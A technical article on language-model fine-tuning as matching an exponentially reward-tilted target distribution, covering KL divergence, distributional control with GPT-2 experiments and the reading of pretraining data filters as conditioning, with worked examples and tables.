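# Training language models from feedback as matching a reward-tilted distribution

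## The base model, the reward and the tilted target

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text by sampling from them. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. That collection contains insults, falsehoods and people's private details, and a model that learns to imitate it also learns to reproduce them, as Korbak explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). In the second stage, developers therefore train the model further on feedback, which in many methods is a number for each text that rates how good it is.

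A developer with scored texts can discard the low-scoring ones and train on the rest, or keep them all and give the high-scoring ones more weight. In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts itself and training pushes it towards the kinds that score well, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. These procedures have little in common, but each can be read as an attempt, sometimes a rough one, to match the same kind of target distribution. That target is a starting distribution over texts with each text's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. The methods differ in how closely they match the target and in how much variety they lose.

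### Probabilities for whole texts

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these next-token probabilities from first to last:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

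A special token marks the end of a text, and its probability is multiplied in like any other token's, so "yes" and "yes, but" are different texts, each with its own probability. If the tokens of a short reply, including the end token, have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the reply has probability 0.01. Long texts have very small probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹), so people mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

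Drawing each token in turn from its next-token distribution amounts to drawing a whole text from π, as Karan and Du note in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out that each next-token distribution summing to one is enough to make the probabilities of all texts sum to one. After π is tilted by the reward, the resulting weights are no longer guaranteed to sum to one.

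The base model is the language model at the start of feedback training, and π0 is its distribution over whole texts. If the model is given a prompt, π0 depends on it, but the notation here omits the prompt.

### Rewards

A reward r(x) is a number assigned to a whole text. It can come from a classifier that estimates how offensive the text is, a simple rule, a verifier that checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, or a reward model, which is a neural network that learns to predict human judgements. To build a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same conversation and ask which is better. In Korbak's description, the network then takes the difference between its scores for the two responses, maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result as the probability that a person picks the first response. This probability depends only on the difference, so adding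 five points to every score would not change it.

### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(p||q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over texts x drawn from p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when p and q agree on every text and positive otherwise.

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters. Suppose a target gives two texts a probability of 0.5 each, and a trained model always produces the same one of them. Forward KL, KL(target||trained model), averages over texts from the target. Half of those are texts the model never produces, so forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL, KL(trained model||target), averages over the model's own texts and is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Forward KL becomes large when a model misses texts that the target contains, while reverse KL becomes large when it produces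 texts that the target lacks.

### The target

The tilted target is the distribution

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts x.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this form and shows that it is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The tilted distribution has a higher expected reward than any other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model.

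π0 supplies the starting odds. Because the formula multiplies, a text to which the base model gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The factor exp(r(x)/β) is the text's multiplier. The temperature β sets the exchange rate: an advantage of β points in reward multiplies a text's odds against another text by e, about 2.72. Z, the partition function, makes the total come to one. It is also the average multiplier under the base model, so a text gains probability when its multiplier is above Z and loses when it is below.

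For example, if four texts have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, their multipliers at β = 1 are 1, 2.718, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying each text's base probability by its multiplier gives 0.400, 0.815, 0.544 and 0.739. These products add to Z = 2.498, and dividing each by Z gives its target probability.

| Text | Base probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.042 |
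| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.326 | 0.232 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.155 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 | 0.296 | 0.571 |
| Z | | | 2.498 | 9.554 |
| Mean reward | 0.70 | | 1.136 | 1.530 |
| KL from the base, in nats | 0 | | 0.220 | 0.802 |

At β = 1, A goes from the most likely text to the least likely, and D's probability roughly triples. B and C have the same reward, so their odds against each other stay at 3 to 2 in every column. They gain a little probability at β = 1 because their multiplier, 2.718, is just above Z. At β = 0.5 their multiplier is 7.389 but Z is 9.554, so they lose probability to D even though their reward is above the base model's average.

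The KL in the last row is KL(π*||π0). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that it equals the target's mean reward divided by β, minus log Z. At β = 1 that is 1.136 − 0.916 = 0.220. The reward gained per nat falls quickly as β decreases. Moving from the base model to β = 1 raises the mean reward by 0.436 and the KL by 0.220 nats, while moving from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the mean reward by another 0.394 and the KL by another 0.582 nats.

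Adding a constant to every reward does not change the target distribution. If every text gets 5 extra points, every multiplier grows by a factor of e^(5/β), Z grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. The level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so it is useful that the target does not depend on it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that each prompt has its own Z, so the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. The scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

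A large β flattens the multipliers towards 1 and returns the base model. At β = 10 the four probabilities are 0.372, 0.308, 0.206 and 0.114, already close to where they began. As β approaches zero, the highest reward drowns out everything else, and at β = 0.1 D has probability 0.9998. If several texts tie for the highest reward, they share all the probability in their base proportions. Had D's reward been 1 instead of 2, then B, C and D would end up at 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. A hard filter that rejects A gives the same three numbers. It is the limiting case in which rejected texts have a multiplier of zero and all accepted texts have the same one. (Notation varies here. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, write β for the inverse of the temperature, so their β = 0 is the base model.)

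### Two things the target is not

The target at β = 1 produces D, the text with the highest reward, about 30% of the time. Its most likely text is B, which has only a middling reward. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising reward alone, with no KL penalty, leads to a model that puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several texts if they tie. With the four texts here, that model would produce D every time. They argue that this would be a bad outcome even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model is supposed to produce varied texts.

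The target also differs from the base model sampled at a lower temperature, although both use the word "temperature". Sampling temperature is a setting at generation time. Lowering it below 1 raises each next-token probability to a power above one and rescales, which makes likely tokens likelier without using the reward. If A, B, C and D were single tokens, a sampling temperature of 0.5 would square their probabilities and rescale them to 0.533, 0.300, 0.133 and 0.033. D, the best text, would become a third as likely, and the mean reward would drop from 0.70 to 0.50.

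Reward tilting comes close to low-temperature sampling when the reward is the base model's own log-probability, or a multiple of it. The tilt then produces what *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the power distribution, in which each whole text's probability is raised to a power and then rescaled. This still differs from low-temperature sampling once texts have more than one token, as Karan and Du show with two-token texts. Their printed probabilities add to 0.90; scaled up to add to one, they are 0.44 for "ab" and 0.28 each for "ba" and "bb". Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives "ab" a probability of 0.56. Squaring token by token gives it only 0.39, because "b" is the likelier first token (0.56 against 0.44) and the sampler sharpens that choice without accounting for how the probability of "b" then splits between "ba" and "bb". *Depth-Entropy Guided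 Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the gap to rescaling at every step instead of once over whole texts. The two procedures agree only if the product of the per-step rescaling factors is the same for every text, and it differs between "ab" and "ba".

### Why the formula is not enough

Korbak and colleagues separate two jobs, deciding on a target distribution and getting samples that match it. The formula finishes only the first.

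Z is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of length 100, and computing the sum exactly requires a reward for each one. Sampling can estimate Z because Z is an average under the base model, which Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) write out explicitly in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*. But texts that are rarely sampled can contribute much of that average. At β = 0.5, D makes up one draw in ten on average and contributes 57% of Z. Ten draws miss D about a third of the time, and the estimate then averages around 4.5, while the true value is 9.554.

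Comparing two given texts is easy, because Z cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities. Generating a text from the target is harder, because a language model writes from left to right and the reward arrives only at the end. Suppose A and D both start with the token "1", and B and C both start with "2". Under the base model each first token has probability 0.5. Under the target at β = 1, "1" must have probability 0.160 + 0.296 = 0.456, and computing this requires the rewards of all four finished texts. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. The target's probability for a next token is proportional to the base model's probability for it times the value of the text so far with that token added, where the value is the average multiplier over all the ways the base model might finish. After "1" that average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2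 × 7.389 = 2.278, and after "2" it is 2.718. For real texts this average is another sum too large to compute, and it is needed at every step.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that an efficient general method for computing Z exactly is unlikely to exist. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and constructs a model that writes m random bits, one per variable. The model stops there if the bits satisfy the formula, and otherwise adds one more symbol before stopping. If a hard filter accepts only texts of exactly m bits, Z is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Multiplying Z by 2^m then gives the number of solutions, and no efficient method is known for counting them. This result concerns exact computation in the worst case, so Z may be easier to compute for typical models and rewards. But a simple reward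 does not guarantee that Z is easy to compute, since the filter in the proof only checks length.

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target using only the base model and the reward. It draws a text from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any text can have. Otherwise it discards the text and draws again. For the four texts, this takes about 3 draws per kept text at β = 1 and 5.7 at β = 0.5. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of draws needed per kept text grows with the largest ratio of target to base probability. For strong tilts, this ratio approaches one over the base model's chance of producing a top-reward text, so if that chance is one in a million, the method needs nearly a million draws per kept text.

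Exact values for unfinished texts would remove the problem. Golowich and colleagues note that sampling would then take a number of steps proportional to the length of the text, but computing the values is typically intractable too. In practice people train a network to estimate them, and small errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the target is a random string of a's and b's, and the estimated value is too high whenever the latest letter is an a. If it is 10% too high, the sampler writes an a 52.4% of the time. Over 10,000 letters it writes about 5,240 a's, while the target has 5,000 give or take 50, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Samplers that go back and erase letters can correct for this, but they need more queries. Golowich and colleagues prove that when the estimates are right only to within a constant factor, the number of queries any general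 sampler needs grows almost with the square of the text's length.

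## Choosing the target that changes the base model least

The formula for the tilted target takes a reward and a temperature as given. Developers often start instead with a requirement on the model's output, such as "no insults" or "half of the biographies should be about women". Many distributions can meet the same requirement. For example, a model that always repeats one polite sentence meets the first. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) proposed choosing the distribution that meets the requirement with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, and called the method Generation with Distributional Control.

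### Requirements as averages

The method expresses each requirement as a feature φ(x), which assigns a number to each text x, and the average that feature should have over texts from the target. The simplest kind of feature is 1 if the text has some property and 0 if it does not, but a classifier's score also works. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, a model should write only about sports and mention a female character half of the time, so the sports feature must average 1.0 and the female-character feature 0.5.

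An average of 1.0 is possible only if every text is about sports, so we can check the sports requirement one text at a time. The requirement on female characters applies to the whole collection, so no single text can meet or violate it.

The method picks the distribution c that minimises KL(c||π0) among all those with the required averages. Staying close to the base model π0 should preserve its fluency. If the base model gave every text the same probability, the method would be the maximum entropy principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes published in 1957, which selects the least specific distribution compatible with some known averages.

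### Why the answer is an exponential tilt

Khalifa and colleagues take the solution from a theorem in information theory. There is exactly one closest distribution, and when every requirement is a proportion strictly between none and all of the texts, it has the form

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) / Z,

with one exponent λ for each requirement. This is the tilted target with the weighted sum of features in place of r(x)/β.

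Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that relies only on KL never being negative. The logarithm of π*(x)/π0(x) is the weighted sum of features minus log Z, so it depends on the text only through its features. Its average under a distribution c therefore depends only on c's average features, and these are the same for every distribution that meets the requirements. The average of log(π*/π0) must then be the same under all of them. Under π* itself, that average is KL(π*||π0). Splitting log(c/π0) into log(c/π*) plus log(π*/π0) and averaging under c gives

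KL(c||π0) = KL(c||π*) + KL(π*||π0).

The last term does not depend on c, and the one before it is zero only when c equals π*. So any other distribution that meets the requirements is further from the base model than π* is, by exactly its KL divergence from π*. The equation is called the Pythagorean identity because it resembles the Pythagorean theorem.

The four texts from the previous section are an example of this. Their target at β = 1 has a mean reward of 1.136 and a KL of 0.220 nats from the base model. A distribution with 86.4% of the probability on B and 13.6% on D has the same mean reward, but its KL from the base model is 0.956 nats. That is the sum of its KL from the target, 0.736, and the target's KL from the base model, 0.220.

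The proof assumes that suitable exponents exist. Dymetman shows that, for a finite set of texts, they exist whenever the required averages lie strictly inside the range that mixtures of texts can reach. For the share of biographies about women, any share above 0 and below 1 qualifies. A requirement that every text must meet puts the average at the edge of the range, where the exponent would have to be infinite. The general theorem handles this case with an extra factor that is 0 for texts the requirements rule out.

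The exponential form is much older than language models. Dymetman traces it through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Every text, or half of the texts

When all the requirements apply to every text, the formula becomes very simple. Let b(x) be 1 if a text meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Every acceptable text has the same feature values, so the exponential is the same constant for all of them and disappears into Z. The closest distribution is then

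π*(x) = π0(x) · b(x) / Z.

This is the hard filter again, with acceptance rate Z. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the base model is −log Z. If a word appears in 0.46% of the base model's texts, requiring it gives a KL divergence of 5.4 nats.

Reaching a target proportion requires a finite exponent λ. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women. To reach 50%, the odds have to rise from 7.4 against 92.6 to 1 against 1, a factor of 12.5, so λ is log 12.5, or 2.53. After rescaling, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before, and each of the others is about half as likely. The relative probabilities of biographies within each group don't change. Properties correlated with gender also shift. For example, if most of the women the base model writes about are actresses, the target contains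 more actresses.

The factor of 12.5 depends on the base model. If 20% of the base model's biographies had been about women, the factor would be 4. With the actual base model, if a developer fixed the reward at one point per biography of a woman, with β = 1, 17.8% of the target's biographies would be about women. Without a KL penalty, the same reward would push the share to 100%. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that a method that maximises a reward for each text cannot express a requirement on the proportion of women across biographies.

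That is true of plain reward maximisation. But once the exponent is known, it can be used as an ordinary reward of 2.53 points per biography of a woman, and reinforcement learning with this reward and a KL penalty at β = 1 has the half-and-half distribution as its optimum. Any target that gives no probability to texts the base model cannot produce is likewise the optimum for the reward β · log(π*(x)/π0(x)). In his thesis, Korbak calls distribution matching strictly more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback, but for targets like these the practical difference is that the developer specifies the share and the fitting procedure finds the reward.

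### Fitting the exponents

For one yes-or-no feature, the base rate determines the exponent. With several overlapping features there is usually no such direct solution, and checking a guess directly would require samples from the target. Khalifa and colleagues use importance weights. They draw 20,000 texts from the base model once and weight each text x by exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)), which is the ratio of its target probability to its base probability, up to the factor Z. The weighted average of a feature over these texts estimates its average under the target. Because this estimate is a function of the exponents, gradient descent can adjust them without new samples until the estimated averages are close to the required ones.

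The estimate is poor when a feature is rare. About 1.5% of the biographies were about scientists, so a sample of 20,000 contains about 300. If gender and profession were independent, only about 20 of the sampled biographies would be about women scientists. The stopping rule is also loose. Khalifa and colleagues stop when the squared error falls below 0.01, which allows an error of 0.1 in a single average, so a fit aiming for 50% women can stop at about 40%.

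Requirements can be added later. Khalifa and colleagues prove that moving to the closest distribution that meets the old requirements, and from there to the closest one that meets both old and new, gives the same result as imposing all the requirements at once. They suggest that the old exponents can be reused directly, but those exponents generally have to change if the new feature is correlated with an old one.

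### Training a model towards the target

Once the exponents are fitted, P(x), the target probability of a text before division by Z, is easy to compute. The remaining problem is to train a model that samples from the target. If samples from the target were available, a developer could train the model to make them more likely, as with ordinary text, which would minimise forward KL.

The distributional policy gradient, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* introduced, does this without target samples. It draws texts from another distribution q, called the proposal, and scales the push from each text by the importance weight P(x)/q(x). Omitting Z multiplies every push by the same factor, which only changes the learning rate. Khalifa and colleagues use a version they call KL-adaptive:

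1. Set both the proposal and the model in training equal to the base model.
2. Draw a batch of texts from the proposal.
3. For each text, compute P(x)/q(x) and push the trained model towards the text in proportion to that weight.
4. At intervals, use the sampled texts to estimate the forward KL from the target to the trained model and to the proposal. If the trained model is closer, copy it into the proposal.
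5. Return to step 2.

With a hard filter, the weight in the first round is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, so the model trains on the base model's filtered output. If the required word occurs in one of every 10,000 texts, only about one in five batches of 2,048 texts contains it, and learning is slow. As the proposal q improves, more of its texts contain the word, and an acceptable text x has weight π0(x)/q(x), which shrinks as q produces x more often. Without this division, a sentence that the model repeated would be trained on more often and become even more frequent.

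The first attempt in the 2019 paper used the model being trained as its own proposal. Training had difficulty converging, probably in part because the sampling distribution changed at every step, so the final algorithm replaces the proposal only when the trained model does better on held-out data. Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out data from the target, so they estimate the KL instead. They compared the adaptive version with a fixed proposal on three words, "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which occur in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 GPT-2 texts, respectively. The adaptive version converged faster, and its advantage was larger for rarer words.

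The 2019 experiments also compared the distributional policy gradient with training on exact samples from the target distribution. The data were strings of 30 random bits that had to contain a fixed pattern, a setting simple enough for exact sampling. For every training set size from 500 to 20,000 strings, the average cross-entropy on test strings was within 2% of that of models trained on exact samples.

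### How it differs from policy gradients

Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning draw a text from the model and update the model towards it in proportion to its reward. If the proposal is the model itself, the distributional policy gradient has the same form, with P(x)/π(x) as the reward, where π is the model in training. But it does not maximise the average of this reward, because the average under the model is the sum of π(x) · P(x)/π(x) over all texts, which is Z for any model that gives every text some probability. Korbak and colleagues make the same point by noting that the reward changes with the model's parameters, so the true gradient of its average has a second term, which the distributional policy gradient leaves out.

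The similarity in form is still useful, because both methods have noisy updates. Reinforcement learning reduces the noise with a baseline, usually the model's average reward, which is subtracted from each text's reward. This leaves the average update unchanged. For the distributional policy gradient, the average is Z, and subtracting it gives

P(x)/π(x) − Z = Z · (π*(x)/π(x) − 1).

This factor is positive for texts the model produces too rarely and negative for texts it produces too often. Without the baseline, no sampled text gets a negative weight, so a text becomes less likely only because others get larger weights. When the model matches the target exactly, the factor is zero for every text. Without the baseline, every sampled text would still get a weight of Z, and the resulting updates would cancel only on average.

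The baseline Z is easier to estimate than the average-reward baseline in reinforcement learning. The average reward changes whenever the model does, but Z stays fixed, so samples from the whole of training can be used to estimate it. When texts come from a separate proposal distribution q, the baseline becomes Z · π(x)/q(x), and Korbak and colleagues show that it still leaves the average update unchanged.

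Tests of the baseline used GPT-2 on ten tasks covering words, topics, sentiment and gender. With batches of 256 texts, the model trained with a baseline needed a million samples before half of its texts contained the word "amazing". Without the baseline, the model never reached half at that batch size. The baseline also reduced the variance of the updates.

### Results on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments in which every text had to meet a requirement. Nine required a particular word, four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics or kitchens, and four required that a classifier give the text a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait". The base model was GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, and the texts were at most 40 tokens long.

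The first of three comparison methods was REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for each acceptable text. The second was REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward. The third, published by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

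REINFORCE quickly reached a high share of acceptable texts, but the texts were strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance". With P(x) as the reward, the model came to repeat a single text. In the "very positive" experiment, all 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. The PPO model produced that sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples, and another 3,560 times. Over the 17 experiments, PPO's average share of acceptable texts was slightly higher than that of Generation with Distributional Control. However, its training was less stable, and it lost variety in this way in 5 of the 17. Generation with Distributional Control stayed closest to GPT-2, came closest to the target in forward KL, and had the best diversity scores overall.

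This is good evidence against reward maximisation without a penalty, but weaker evidence against the KL-penalised objective. The optimum of that objective keeps acceptable texts in their base proportions, as the hard filter does. Two sentences made up 80% of the output most likely because PPO had not reached this optimum, and a better-tuned run might have come closer.

Only Generation with Distributional Control was tested on proportions, because the other methods could not represent them. The base model was the GPT-2 model fine-tuned on biographies. A biography counted as about a woman if enough of its pronouns were female, and its profession was identified using word lists.

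| Experiment | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports only, half women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art only, half women | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
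| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics only, half women | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science only, half women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

For the gender-only experiment, Khalifa and colleagues give the share of women as 36.7% in their results table and 35.6% in their text. Every feature that started away from its goal moved towards it, and business and politics, which began near 10%, stayed there. They say the experiments combining a profession with gender reached the desired averages, but the share of women in those experiments was between 28.8% and 37.7%. The result was worst for scientists, the rarest group.

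### Why the models fell short

Part of the gap may already be in the fitted target. If the exponent for gender stopped at the edge of its tolerance, the target had about 40% women, which is close to 36.7%. Training may also have ended too early. In the 17 experiments, the share of acceptable texts was still rising when training stopped, after 30,000 steps in the main text and 3,000 in the appendix.

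Forward KL also gives little incentive to close the last part of the gap. Suppose a model matches the target within each group but has 36.7% women where the target has 50%. Its forward KL is 0.037 nats, compared with 0.647 for the base model. It has removed 94% of the divergence but is still 13 percentage points short of the target share.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the language model itself was a limit. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". These are exact samples from the target, so they have no errors from exponents or importance weights. The researchers trained GPT-2 on all but 500 of these texts, which they held out for validation. When the validation loss was lowest, only 56% of the model's texts contained the word. Higher shares came with higher validation loss, which means the model was memorising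 its training texts.

They conclude that it is hard to impose some requirements strictly without moving far from the base model. They mention the extreme case of a filter that accepts or rejects each sentence according to a hash, a scrambling function whose output looks random. A model that writes one token at a time would have to predict the hash of a sentence it has not finished. But the experiment with "amazing" covers one word, one small model and about 4,100 training texts. More texts might have raised the share before memorisation began, so the 56% could be due to a shortage of data as well as to the model.

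### What has followed

These results all date from the GPT-2 era and rely on very short texts and features as crude as pronoun counts, so they do not show how well the method would work on current models. Korbak's thesis extends the method to models that respond to prompts, with tests on translation, summarisation and code generation. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) replaces forward KL with a wider family of divergences. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the distributional policy gradient as a way to train a proposal distribution.

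*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) gives two methods for controlling proportions. One minimises the squared gap between the model's averages and the required ones, plus a small multiple of the KL divergence from the base model. It estimates both terms from the model's own samples and doesn't fit exponents separately. As the multiple approaches zero, the solution should approach the distribution that meets the requirements while changing the base model least.

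*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) combines a reward with required proportions for prompts whose responses fall into groups by perspective. It proves that the KL divergence from any model to the reward-tilted target splits into a term for differences in the groups' shares and a term for differences within the groups. If a developer fixes the shares, the distribution closest to the target keeps the target's relative probabilities within each group and rescales each group to its required share.

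*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) addresses models that can correctly state a distribution but fail to sample from it. It builds on group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that draws several outputs per prompt and scores each against the group's average. Scoring the whole group by how well it matches the required distribution gives every output the same score, so each one's difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues therefore give each outcome its own signal, which measures how far the model over- or under-produces that outcome. Training on this signal brought models substantially closer to distributions they had not seen in training, although the method covers only finite sets of outcomes.

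## Filtering a corpus by score as conditioning on an event

Generation with Distributional Control starts from a finished language model. Developers also filter at an earlier stage, when they choose the documents for pretraining. They score every document in a large collection, usually text from the web, drop those below a threshold and train on the rest. The collection has a distribution of its own, in which the probability p(x) of a document x is its share of all the documents. Suppose the filter keeps documents with a score r(x) of at least t, and a share A of the documents passes. The kept documents then have the distribution

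p(x | r(x) ≥ t) = p(x)/A if r(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

The filtered distribution is the corpus distribution conditioned on the event "the score is acceptable", by the definition of conditional probability. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the output of a web-text filter in the same form. The filtered distribution is also the limiting case of a corpus tilt, which is the tilted target with a corpus in place of the base model. The acceptance rate A replaces the normalizing constant Z.

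Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model π to minimise the average of −log π(x) over the kept documents. That average is the entropy of the kept documents, which doesn't depend on the model, plus KL(filtered corpus||π), so training on filtered text minimises the forward KL to the conditioned corpus. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the model at the minimum matches the conditioned corpus exactly.

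### How a filter moves topic shares

Suppose a topic makes up a share s of the corpus, its documents pass the filter at rate a, and all documents pass at rate A. The topic's share after filtering is then s · a/A. For example, suppose 2% of 100,000 documents are about the topic, 30% of those pass, and 80% of all documents pass. Then 600 of the 80,000 remaining documents are about the topic, so its share falls from 2% to 0.75%.

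The change in a topic's share depends only on the ratio a/A. If 90% of a topic's documents pass this filter, the topic's share grows by an eighth, even though the filter removes a tenth of its documents. The same formula applies inside a topic. If half of the documents on the 2% topic pass at 10% and the other half at 50%, the ratio between the two halves becomes 1 to 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cultural biases in content moderation and the many languages of the web among the difficulties of filtering, and both can make acceptance rates differ between groups of writers.

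Developers can correct such a shift. To remove text related to biological weapons, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, first flagged documents with at least two terms from a blocklist. In one version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training. The researchers replaced the documents it rejected with flagged documents it had approved, so that scientific text would stay about as common as before.

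Some cleaning steps are not conditioning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, filtering out sexual content and similar material, and redacting personal information before pretraining. Removing exact duplicates is a corpus tilt with finite rewards, because it multiplies the probability of a document with 50 copies by 1/50 before rescaling. Redaction creates documents that the original corpus did not contain, so no tilt of that corpus can produce the result.

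### The filter compared with an exponential tilt

If the corpus has the same distribution as the base model over the four texts from the first section, a filter that keeps texts with a reward of at least 1 removes A. The exponential tilt with the same mean reward as the filtered corpus has a temperature of β = 0.934, so each extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by e^(1/0.934), or about 2.92.

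| Text | Corpus | Reward | After the filter | After the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.148 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.323 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.215 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.314 |
| Mean reward | 0.70 | | 1.167 | 1.167 |
| KL from the corpus, in nats | 0 | | 0.511 | 0.252 |

The filter moves about twice as far from the corpus as the tilted distribution with the same mean reward. It multiplies the probability of every accepted text by 1/0.6, so D gains by the same factor as B and C despite its higher reward, and all the improvement comes from removing A. If the developer wants a high average reward, the extra 0.259 nats of divergence bring no benefit.

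The tilt still produces A about 15% of the time, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants no rejected text. A hard filter is optimal for that goal because, of all distributions containing only accepted texts, it gives the one closest to its starting point. But the last few percent add a lot of divergence. The closest distribution with 95% accepted texts is 0.333 nats from the corpus, and going from 95% to 100% adds another 0.178 nats, about a third of the total.

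### What a quality filter selects

Many pretraining filters select for quality rather than safety. A common method trains a classifier to tell a small set of good documents, such as encyclopedia articles or curated answers to questions, from ordinary web text, then keeps the web documents that the classifier rates most like the good ones. The documents it keeps may still differ from the good set.

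Nait Saada and colleagues show why a corpus filtered by a classifier's score need not resemble the good set. The score of an ideal classifier rises with the ratio p_good(x)/p_web(x), so a document scores high if it is much more common in the good set than on the web. Weighting each web document by this ratio would give p_web · p_good/p_web = p_good, the good distribution. This is a corpus tilt with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and β = 1. Filtering instead keeps the documents whose ratio is above a threshold, in the same proportions as on the web, so the filtered corpus can be far from the good set.

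They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered more and more strictly. Accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions generally rose as the filter got stricter. For every good set except the benchmark's own questions, the loss on that set fell at first and then rose. With two of the good sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on that set than unfiltered web text did. When they split one good set into ten parts by score, the loss on the top part, which looked least like the web, fell steadily as the filter tightened, while the loss on the bottom part rose sharply.

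Resampling web text to match the good set gave a lower loss on that set than filtering did, as the tilt would suggest. But when the good set was a varied collection of instructions and answers, the filter gave better benchmark accuracy. In a further experiment, one round of filtering produced a good set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web text selected by a second round of filtering, with the new set as its reference, reached 53.8%. The paper concludes that quality filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad text at scale.

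A filter can also condition on an event the developer did not intend. One of the good sets contained shorter documents than the web corpus, so the classifier learned to score shorter documents as better. Changing the good documents in its training data did not fix this, but using shorter web documents as the negative examples did.

Filters that score each document separately also don't account for variety. *CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores a document by how much its log-probability rises when a small model trains further on examples of the target task, and keeps the highest scorers. The derivation starts with the problem of choosing the best set of documents as a whole, and must assume that documents are independent to score each one separately. Two near-copies of a good document both get high scores, so the paper advises removing duplicates first.

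### When unfiltered text wins

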